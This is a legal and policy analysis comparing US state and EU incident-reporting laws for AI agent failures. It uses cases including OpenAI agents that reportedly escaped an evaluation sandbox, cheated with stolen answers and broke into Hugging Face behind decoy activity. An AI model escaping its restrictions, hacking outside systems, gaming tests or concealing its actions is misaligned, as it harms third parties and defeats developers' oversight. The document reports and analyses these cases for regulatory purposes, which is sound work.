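New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's wording. Both use the same thresholds and the same four kinds of incident, as shown in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* for New York and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the full text of SB 315. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

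| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California |
| Incidents covered | Four kinds | The same four | The same four |
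| Main deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the main report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
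| Contents | Date, reasons, short description, internal use | The same | Date, reasons, short description; the state's form also covers internal use |
| Open to public records requests | No | No | No |
| Reports from the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
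| First annual summary due | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadlines in Illinois and New York also differ in when they start. Suppose that an engineer finds good evidence of a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on 1 February 2027, and the company confirms it on 20 February. The Illinois deadline is 9 a.m. on 4 February. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 February and had until 7 March. New York's wording is less clear. It refers to a reasonable belief but also to 72 hours from a "determination", so a developer might claim that its time began only with the confirmation. However, the reference to a reasonable belief would then have little purpose.

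A developer whose models are used in all three states would be wise to meet the Illinois deadline in each. California's 15-day deadline will then matter mainly to developers that the other two laws don't cover.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Most commercial models will be covered because New Yorkers use them. An unreleased model that a developer trains and tests entirely in California might not be, although unreleased models caused some of the most serious failures of 2026. California's SB 53 has no such limit, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California explicitly meant the law to apply outside the state. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic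 research on AI models.

Descriptions of New York's RAISE Act written in 2025 can be out of date, because the legislature repealed the first version before it took effect and replaced it with one much closer to California's law.

SB 315 does not say when incident reporting starts in Illinois, but 1 January 2027 is the safer date to plan for. Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology vendor, gives that date for both the law as a whole and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could suggest a later start, because it lists incident reporting in a sentence that opens with 1 January 2028. But SB 315 attaches the 2028 date only to safety frameworks and independent audits.

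New York has started to build an enforcement staff. Its new AI office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened a portal on 10 November for developers to register. Members of the public can report incidents once the law takes effect (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

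The New York office can also write rules, including rules that require more information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). It could use this power to ask for a root cause or a follow-up report without a new law.

### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

Three of the four kinds of incident clearly don't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is deception, which Arnold and Llerena break down into three elements, all of which must be present.

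**Deception of the developer.** OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions on them and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. This looks like an attempt to fool OpenAI, which set the test, but getting around a barrier is not necessarily deceptive. The agents may simply have used every means they could find to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July 2026, public reports did not indicate whether the agents had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI.

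Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, mentions that Hugging Face described decoy activity meant to obscure what the intruder was doing. The decoys are good evidence of concealment, but they were part of the attack on Hugging Face, and the definition requires deception "against the frontier developer", which was OpenAI. Decoys that fooled only Hugging Face would not count. The transcripts OpenAI later shared with outside investigators would be better evidence of whether the model deceived OpenAI than anything Hugging Face saw.

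Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The intrusion began in an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safeguards, but that evaluation measured how well the models could hack simulated targets in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because as far as they know nobody designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. The wording supports their view, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit.

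Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less than an event that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. It did show that the models could carry out a cyberattack on their own, but most improvements in AI models increase the harm they could do in the wrong circumstances. If that increase were enough, nearly every new model would meet this element.

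There is also a reasonable argument that the event meets the definition. The model's conduct has to demonstrate a greater risk, but it doesn't have to cause a catastrophe. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. According to Bailey, OpenAI itself publicly called the intrusion the first genuine AI safety incident, which would make it awkward for the company to tell California that the event revealed no material increase in risk.

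An incident must meet all three elements, so the category is narrower than any one of them suggests. Suppose a lawyer estimates a 50% chance that a court would find deception, an 80% chance that the exclusion does not apply, and a 30% chance that the court would find materially increased risk. If these are independent, the chance that a report was due is 12% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3).

Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the intrusion. Bailey, in an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says flatly that it would not have triggered reporting in any of the three states, but he does not go through the elements of each law. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious answer is better supported. In practice both answers lead to the same result, because a developer that honestly doubts whether it has to report can usually defend a decision not to.

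They also point out that the reporting requirement is circular. A developer owes officials a report only if a model was deceptive and has become more dangerous, but officials need information from the developer to judge both conditions. On 20 July, when OpenAI first connected the attack to its own agents, it could not have known whether either condition was met.

A reporting duty would not have made this intrusion public any sooner. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July, while a 72-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July, and California's on 4 August. A wider law would have mattered more for the German wiki case, if OpenAI's staff did know about it early.

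### California's position and the dispute over SB 53

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the intrusion to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's view is not a court ruling, but it matters a lot in practice because a developer can now cite it in a similar case and private citizens cannot sue for the penalty. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

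Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the narrower law was a mistake. His earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. It did not require deception, so it would have removed one obstacle in the Hugging Face case. But the argument about increased risk would have remained, so SB 1047 might not have settled the matter either.

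In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature gives the main reasons for keeping the law narrow. It wanted targeted rules that balance AI's benefits against its risks, and it wanted to spare smaller companies that are behind the frontier. These are good reasons to limit which companies have to report, but weaker reasons to limit which incidents the largest developers report, since a report takes so little work. A narrow definition of a reportable incident also saves officials from sorting through trivial cases, but a broader one would probably still produce a manageable number of reports because there are so few frontier developers.

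California's annual review may not fix the problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident. By contrast, the New York and Illinois agencies' annual reports must include any changes they recommend to the law as a whole. New York may act before its first report. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal for a second, stricter law.

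California may still learn something about failures like the Hugging Face intrusion from summaries of developers' risk assessments. Whether or not an incident has occurred, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. A developer that had assessed the risk of its agents escaping a test would have to summarise the results, though the summaries are confidential and SB 53 does not require them to describe particular events.

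### Has federal law displaced these duties?

As of early December 2026, no federal law or order appears to have displaced the state reporting duties. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes an order in which President Trump argues that 50 different sets of state rules would hold back innovation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can direct federal lawyers to challenge it in court. The law remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. In November, New York was still preparing to enforce its law.

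Congress could change this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in July 2026, would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. A federal law like this could therefore cover more agent failures than the state laws do, even if it replaced them.

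If a federal reporting rule leaves the state laws in place, a developer could comply with each state's law by following the federal rule, provided that the state has recognised it as at least equally strict. New York would still require a copy of every report. Illinois would recognise a federal rule only if it also required independent audits, so a developer could end up following the federal rule for California and New York but reporting separately to Illinois.

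### The retailer's failure under the state laws

Suppose the retailer that lost 30,000 orders and misdirected €400,000 were based in Chicago, and its vendor were a large frontier developer. The retailer would not have to report to any of the three states, because it trains no frontier models. The vendor could have a duty to report only if the failure were a critical safety incident. It wasn't one, because nobody was injured and there is no sign that the model deceived the vendor.

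The loss is also far below the threshold. If the same fault had cost 2,000 retailers $400,000 each on the same night, the total would be $800 million, which is still too low. With 3,000 retailers, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the vendor could argue that an agent that misunderstood its task had neither stolen anything nor evaded anyone's control. The three states might then receive no mandatory report of the failure.

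## Comparing which agent harms each regime captures

Older laws on data protection, cybersecurity, securities and product safety can require a company to report an agent failure even when no AI law does. Whether they apply depends on the damage and the kind of company, regardless of whether an agent was the cause. But of the ten failures compared here, only three clearly require a report today: a data leak, a death in a hospital and a power cut. Statistics based on such reports will therefore misrepresent how agents fail, even if every company obeys the law.

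### General laws that can require a report

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | Loss, destruction, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
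| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident affecting their computer systems | 4 hours after classing it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| US state breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' data | Someone obtains certain personal data without authorisation | Varies; 30 days in California and New York |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023, US | Companies with shares listed in the US | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
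| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), US | Operators of critical infrastructure, once the final rule takes effect | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |
| Medical device rules, EU and US | Manufacturers, and in the US also hospitals | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could lead to one | EU: 10 days for a death, 15 for most other cases. US manufacturers: usually 30 days |
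| US crash reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | A crash with a death, a hospital visit or certain other serious features | Five days; monthly for minor crashes of driverless vehicles |

The GDPR covers the widest range of companies. Thomas Helbing's legal guide, *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, explains that a company must tell the people affected when a breach poses a high risk to them. Article 33, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, requires a company that misses the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator to explain the delay. It also requires a vendor that loses a retailer's customer data to tell the retailer.

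These rules may become looser. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and revisit which breaches companies have to report (Diario Sabemos, 2026, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*). The European Commission's original proposal would have limited reports to high-risk breaches, which would probably have exempted the retailer's deleted orders. The changes are not yet law, and Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

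US state breach laws are narrower than the GDPR. They typically protect data that a thief could use, such as a social security number or the login to a bank account, and they apply when someone obtains the data. If an agent destroys customer records without exposing them, these laws usually don't require the firm to report it.

The SEC rule is unusual because the report is public. But the four-day deadline starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", which leaves some time to keep investigating.

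CIRCIA does not yet require private companies to report incidents. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the detailed rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The law targets a broad range of owners and operators in 16 sectors, but the final rule could change its scope considerably (Covington, *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead*, 2026). Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower rule.

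Medical device and crash reporting rules have much lower thresholds than the AI laws. A manufacturer may have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence could cause a death, and the operator of a driverless car has to report a crash that did just over $1,000 of damage. Regulators in both fields had decades of experience with accidents before AI arrived, and they can usually tell which company's product was involved.

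### Ten failures to compare

The retailer, the hiring agent and the two OpenAI cases are familiar from earlier sections. The rest are invented.

1. The retailer's purchasing agent deletes 30,000 orders and misdirects €400,000.
2. The retailer's customer service agent emails a file to a stranger. It contains the names and driving licence numbers of 50,000 customers, 2,000 of them in California.
3. A hiring agent rejects applicants from an ethnic minority.
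4. A hospital's triage agent takes too long to flag an urgent case, and the patient dies.
5. An agent at a power company switches off the wrong equipment, and 200,000 homes lose power for six hours.
6. OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
7. OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with thousands of posts.
8. An outsider tricks a developer's agent into handing over the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody is injured.
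9. An agent at a machinery manufacturer orders €50 million of parts that the company cannot use or return.
10. The power company's agent is about to cut the supply again when an engineer stops it.

Several assumptions affect the results. Each invented agent runs on a model from a large developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The power company and the manufacturer are listed in New York, while the retailer and the developer in the weights case are privately owned. The hospital and the power company each have an American counterpart that suffers the same failure, so US law can be tested too.

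In the table, "Yes" means a report is clearly due, and "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could defend either answer. A dash means no report is due, or almost certainly none is. DORA and the crash reporting order have no column because none of the ten failures involves a financial firm or a vehicle.

| Failure | GDPR | NIS2 | US state breach laws | SEC rule | CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Medical device rules | AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | AI Act, Article 55 | State AI laws |
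| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purchasing agent | Arguable | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Customer data leak | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Arguable | – |
| 3. Hiring discrimination | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Arguable | – |
| 4. Triage death | – | Arguable | – | – | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Yes | – |
| 5. Power cut | – | Yes | – | Arguable | Arguable | – | – | – | – |
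| 6. Hugging Face | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | – | Arguable | – | – | Arguable | Arguable |
| 7. German wiki | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 8. Stolen weights | – | Arguable | – | – | Arguable | – | – | Arguable | – |
| 9. €50 million loss | – | Arguable | – | Arguable | Arguable | – | – | – | – |
| 10. Near miss | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The leak, the triage death and the power cut clearly require a report now. The hiring case will require one from December 2027, if the system is new enough. Whether four other cases require a report depends on arguments that a company could reasonably win. The wiki and the near miss require no report.

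None of the ten failures in the table clearly falls under the state AI laws, which are meant for catastrophes. Nine fall well short of one. The tenth, the triage death, involves a kind of harm the laws cover, but an agent that works too slowly is not out of control in any ordinary sense.

### Why some of the answers are uncertain

Much of the doubt about how NIS2, the SEC rule and CIRCIA apply to agents is over whether an agent has compromised a computer system if it only misused access that the company gave it. An incident doesn't have to be malicious. The SEC said when it adopted its rule that an accidental event can count as "unauthorized", and NIS2 covers any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data or services. A listed company whose agent wiped its order database would therefore struggle to argue that this was not a cybersecurity incident.

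These laws are harder to apply to the €50 million loss. The manufacturer's systems worked, its data stayed intact, and the orders went out exactly as the agent wrote them. A regulator could argue that the agent corrupted the company's purchasing records, but the company probably has the better case. If so, it would not have to report the loss, even though a leak of 50,000 licence numbers requires several reports.

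The loss would still appear in the manufacturer's accounts if it were large enough to matter, perhaps as a charge for surplus stock. A company listed in the EU also has a general duty to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible, whether or not anyone compromised a system. If a bank had suffered the loss, DORA's €100,000 threshold for economic damage would be easy to pass, but the bank could likewise object that its systems had worked.

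Other cells depend on facts or on a single definition:

- **Purchasing agent, GDPR.** A report was due only if losing the orders put customers at risk, which restoring them from a backup that morning would probably have prevented.
- **Triage death, Article 73.** Emergency patient triage is a listed high-risk use, but medical device law takes over if the agent is also a medical device, which is likely.
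- **Triage death, NIS2.** A hospital has to report an agent that stopped responding more clearly than one that ranked the patient wrongly, because only the first is plainly a loss of service.
- **Power cut, SEC rule.** Investors in a large power company may not care about a six-hour interruption.
- **Hugging Face, GDPR and state breach laws.** The answer depends on whose data was in the customer content that the agents reached. Hugging Face or its customers would owe these reports, since OpenAI did not hold the data.
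- **Stolen weights, NIS2.** For cloud providers, EU rules treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident. It is unclear whether selling access to a model over the internet makes a developer a cloud provider.

The CIRCIA column could change completely when the final rule appears. The column might then include the retailer's failures if the retailer were a large American company, because the US government counts commercial facilities, including shops, among its 16 critical sectors.

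NIS2 defines a near miss but lets companies choose whether to report one. Because the engineer stopped the power company's agent before it caused a blackout, the company may not have had to report the agent's fault, and the authorities may never learn of it.

### Who reports, and whether the public learns

| Failure | Who must report | To whom | Would the public learn of it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
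| 1. Purchasing agent | The retailer, if customers were at risk | Data protection authority | Probably not |
| 2. Customer data leak | The retailer | Data protection authority, affected customers, California's attorney general | Yes, though perhaps not that an agent was involved |
| 3. Hiring discrimination | The vendor, after the employer alerts it; from December 2027 | National market surveillance authority | Only if the authority acts publicly or applicants sue |
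| 4. Triage death | The device maker; in the US also the hospital; the model's developer if it finds out | Medical device regulator; AI Office | In the US, through a public database; in the EU, probably not |
| 5. Power cut | The power company | National cybersecurity authority | The power cut, yes; the agent's part in it, perhaps not |
| 6. Hugging Face | OpenAI, on the better view; Hugging Face for any personal data | AI Office; data protection authority | Yes, because both companies published accounts |
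| 7. German wiki | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, because researchers and Reuters found out |
| 8. Stolen weights | The developer, under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Probably not |
| 9. €50 million loss | The manufacturer, if the SEC rule or NIS2 applies | Investors; national cybersecurity authority | The loss, probably; the cause, perhaps not |
| 10. Near miss | Nobody | Nobody, unless the company volunteers it | No |

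The two columns on the right show little connection between the duty to report a case and what the public learns about it. The public knows most about the Hugging Face and wiki cases, where the duty to report was doubtful or absent. It would probably hear nothing about the stolen weights, even if the developer reported the theft within five days.

Only the leak triggers a legal duty that reliably produces a public record. The retailer has to write to the people affected, and California's attorney general posts copies of such notices online when more than 500 California residents are affected. The notice would probably describe "an error in our customer service system", so someone searching for agent failures could easily miss it.

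A form can also hide the agent's role. Mascellino describes a more detailed form that CISA introduced in November 2026. It includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An agent that misuses its own permissions doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so two companies with identical failures might well choose different answers.

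### A worked example with 1,000 failures

Suppose that agents cause 1,000 failures in a year, divided as shown below. The figures are invented, but the share of each kind that triggers a reporting duty roughly follows the pattern in the ten cases under current law. Suppose also that companies report half of the failures they must legally report. The other half go unreported because nobody notices them, someone misreads the law, or the company decides to stay silent.

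| Kind of failure | Failures | Share that triggers a duty | Reportable | Reported | Share of all failures | Share of all reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss | 400 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Loss or damage to a business | 250 | 8% | 20 | 10 | 25% | 13% |
| Leak of personal data | 120 | 75% | 90 | 45 | 12% | 56% |
| Unauthorised activity on outsiders' systems | 100 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 10% | 6% |
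| Discrimination | 80 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| Disruption of an essential service | 30 | 80% | 24 | 12 | 3% | 15% |
| Death or injury | 20 | 80% | 16 | 8 | 2% | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

The authorities receive 80 reports in total, and these are not a representative sample of agent failures. Data leaks make up more than half of the reports but only about one in eight failures. Deaths and injuries are five times as common among the reports as among all failures, while business losses are half as common. The reports include no discrimination cases and no near misses, although near misses are the largest group of failures.

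Stricter enforcement would not correct this distortion, because it comes from the triggers. If every company obeyed the law, the authorities would receive 160 reports instead of 80, but the percentages in the last column would be the same. Only different triggers or other sources of information can remove the distortion.

Uneven compliance further increases the share of reports that involve data leaks. A company that leaks data often has to tell thousands of customers, so it has little to gain by hiding the leak from the authority. If companies reported 90% of 90 reportable leaks and half of 70 other reportable incidents, leaks would make up 81 of the 116 reports, or 70%.

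A change in the law can also look like a change in the technology. Suppose that half of the discrimination cases become reportable when Article 73 starts to apply to hiring systems, and that companies again report half of those. The authorities would receive 20 reports of discrimination, a fifth of the new total of 100, after receiving none the year before, even though agents discriminated just as often in both years. The actual increase in reports will be slower because older systems are exempt, but a gradual rise would be even easier to mistake for a trend in agents' behavior.

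Incidents can also be counted more than once. A single cyber incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. If each of the 12 disruptions in the example were reported to three agencies, a raw count would attribute 36 of 104 reports (35%) to disruptions, although they make up 3% of all failures.

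The EU has a similar problem. In an earlier draft of the data reforms, the Council of the EU acknowledged that reporting requirements in several laws duplicate one another. The Commission proposed a single EU entry point for cybersecurity incident reports. Member states prefer one in each country, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. National entry points could still spare a company from filing the same report several times, but someone would have to match reports from different countries before counting incidents across the EU.

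### Why no reports does not mean no failures

An analyst who knew the two rates in the example could work backwards from the reports to the true figure. For data leaks, dividing 45 reports by 0.75 and then by 0.5 gives 120. But nobody knows either rate with any precision for real agents.

The number of near misses cannot be estimated from mandatory reports, even in principle. No near miss triggers a duty to report, so the count would be zero whether there were four near misses or 40,000.

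Where the law asks for some of the events, zero is weak evidence. If each failure independently has a chance r of leading to a report, the chance that n failures lead to none is:

(1 − r)^n

For unauthorised activity on outsiders' systems, r is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%. Twenty such failures would produce no reports 36% of the time, and it would take 59 for that chance to fall below 5%. A regulator that received no reports could therefore be fairly confident that there had been fewer than 59 of these failures, but not that there had been none.

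Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision every month. They also used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so the database tracked the trend little better than guessing would have.

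Counts for recent months are especially unreliable. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the database, so a low count for autumn may just mean that the records have not arrived yet.

### What other sources can add

Combining sources finds more failures, and the overlap between them helps to estimate how many both have missed. Suppose that journalists and victims, without using the official reports, uncover 40 of the year's data leaks. Of these, 15 are also among the 45 that companies reported. Together the two sources have found 70 separate leaks. Since the official reports contain 15 of the journalists' 40, or 37.5%, they probably contain about 37.5% of all leaks. The estimated total is:

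45 × 40 / 15 = 120

This method works only if appearing in one source doesn't make a leak more likely to appear in the other. Large leaks tend to appear in both, and a company's letters to customers often prompt the press coverage. If the overlap were 30 instead of 15, the estimate would fall to 60, half of the true number. For agent failures, the method will usually underestimate the total, so its result is still useful as a rough minimum.

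The sources also have to describe the same event in enough common detail for someone to match their reports. A company may report "a database outage", while a customer complains about a missing order and a developer writes about a misaligned model. Without a date, the product's name and some shared reference, someone could easily count one failure as three.

Reporting systems benefit most from sources with different strengths. In an emergency room study described by Wei and Heim, staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. At least ten smaller systems supplement the main US system for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Pesticide reporting is even more spread out and draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, because the people harmed are often far from whoever used the product.

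For agents, the useful sources differ by the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Source that could fill the gap | What it would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near miss | Voluntary reports from staff; outside evaluators with access to logs | Companies with no such access or reporting scheme |
| Loss or damage to a business | Insurance claims, company accounts | Losses that a company absorbs or puts down to human error |
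| Unauthorised activity on outsiders' systems | Website owners, independent researchers | Agents that leave no recognisable traces |
| Discrimination | Audits, complaints to equality bodies | Patterns that no single applicant can see |

Insurance claims would probably add the most information about business losses, because a company has to report a loss to its insurer to be paid for it. But insurers keep claims private, and companies worried about AI exclusions in their policies have a reason not to mention the agent in a claim.

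Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether agents are becoming more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues divided self-driving incidents by the miles the cars had driven. The monthly number of incidents barely changed, but the rate per mile appeared to fall. That decline could have been due to chance. AI agents have no public equivalent of miles driven. If agents did five times as much work as the year before and failures doubled, each task would be 60% less likely to go wrong.

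## Choosing the terms of a reporting rule that firms will follow

Firms are most likely to follow a reporting rule if the first report is quick and confidential, if prompt reporters escape punishment, and if someone else may reveal the failure anyway. Aviation has used terms like these for decades. Proposals for AI focus on widening the definition of an incident and shortening the deadlines. These changes would close gaps in current laws but do little about failures that a firm never notices or decides to hide.

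The most concrete proposal is AB 1, a California bill that would strengthen SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 and summarises it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) also describes the new threshold for models.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
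| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Incidents | Four kinds, three of which require injury or enormous damage | A wider definition that includes the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | The state assigns them to large developers |

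According to Mowshowitz, the bill largely follows recommendations the state published in November. The legislature's session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), so these terms may change. AB 1 covers only developers of the most advanced models, so the retailer would still not have to report anything.

### Harm, near misses or surprising behaviour

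A trigger based on harm is easy to apply because a firm can usually tell whether someone was hurt or how much money it lost. Officials also have few reports to handle, but those reports arrive only after the damage has occurred.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 to pass on such warnings. The retailer's near miss could be just as useful to others, because even if its bank stops the wrong payments, the next retailer with the same agent may have a less careful bank.

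Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they harm nobody. They also want firms to report what would most improve officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failed safeguards. Deception would be enough to require a report, but an incident would no longer have to involve it. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify because OpenAI's safeguards failed.

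"Unexpected" is a risky word to put in a law, however, because a developer that had predicted its agents would break out of a test could argue that nothing unexpected had happened. A list of observable events would be harder to dispute. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent uses a system without permission, gets past a restriction, or exceeds a spending limit.

A broad trigger may produce too many trivial reports. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Britain's data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that roughly a third of them were about incidents that did not need to be reported. Some proposed definitions of an AI incident would produce even more trivial reports. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) includes events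 that lead to "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", which a busy agent could produce every day.

How much this matters depends on how much work each report takes. Arnold and Llerena would combine a wide trigger with a light report and keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. If officials spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 hypothetical failures in the earlier example, they would need 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. Real failures could be a hundred times as common, which would require about 30 people or a good way to decide which reports to read closely. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list this sorting among the early choices that will shape California's policy for years.

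A firm could report near misses in a quarterly table, with one line for each, and send a full account only if the authority asks.

### Developers, deployers or both

Deployers see the damage from a failure, but developers are better placed to see a pattern across customers. Suppose a faulty model update makes purchasing agents at 40 retailers delete 200 orders each. Each retailer loses little and may blame its own settings. The developer could link all 8,000 deletions to the update, but only if the retailers tell it about them. A reporting duty on deployers alone would therefore miss the common cause, and a duty on developers alone would miss the small cases.

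The deployer and the vendor should each report what they know about a failure. The deployer would describe the task, the agent's permissions and the loss, and the vendor would describe the model version, recent changes and similar complaints. A shared reference number would keep officials from counting the failure twice.

Deployers don't necessarily need a new regulator. Agarwal and Nene propose adding AI incidents to the duties that Indian telecom companies already have and having an existing government body collect the reports. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) likewise expect that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that reports uncover. A bank's regulator, for example, understands misdirected payments better than an AI office would. But nobody regulates an ordinary shop's ordering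 systems, so a purely sector-based rule would leave out the retailer.

The burden on small deployers is a serious objection. A 40-hour investigation takes one person a week, which a firm with five staff can hardly spare. But headcount is a poor basis for an exemption, because a small firm can give an agent control of a large bank account. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose thresholds that match the purpose of a rule and to change the measure if it stops working. A better measure would be how much money or how many people an agent can affect in a day. Firms below the threshold could send the vendor a few lines about the incident and let the vendor do the analysis.

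Developers worry that new rules favour large firms. This is a fair objection to the compulsory monitoring that OpenAI asked California for in August 2026, since OpenAI said its own new safeguards "require meaningful compute", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The objection is much weaker against compulsory reporting, because a half-page incident report costs almost nothing by comparison.

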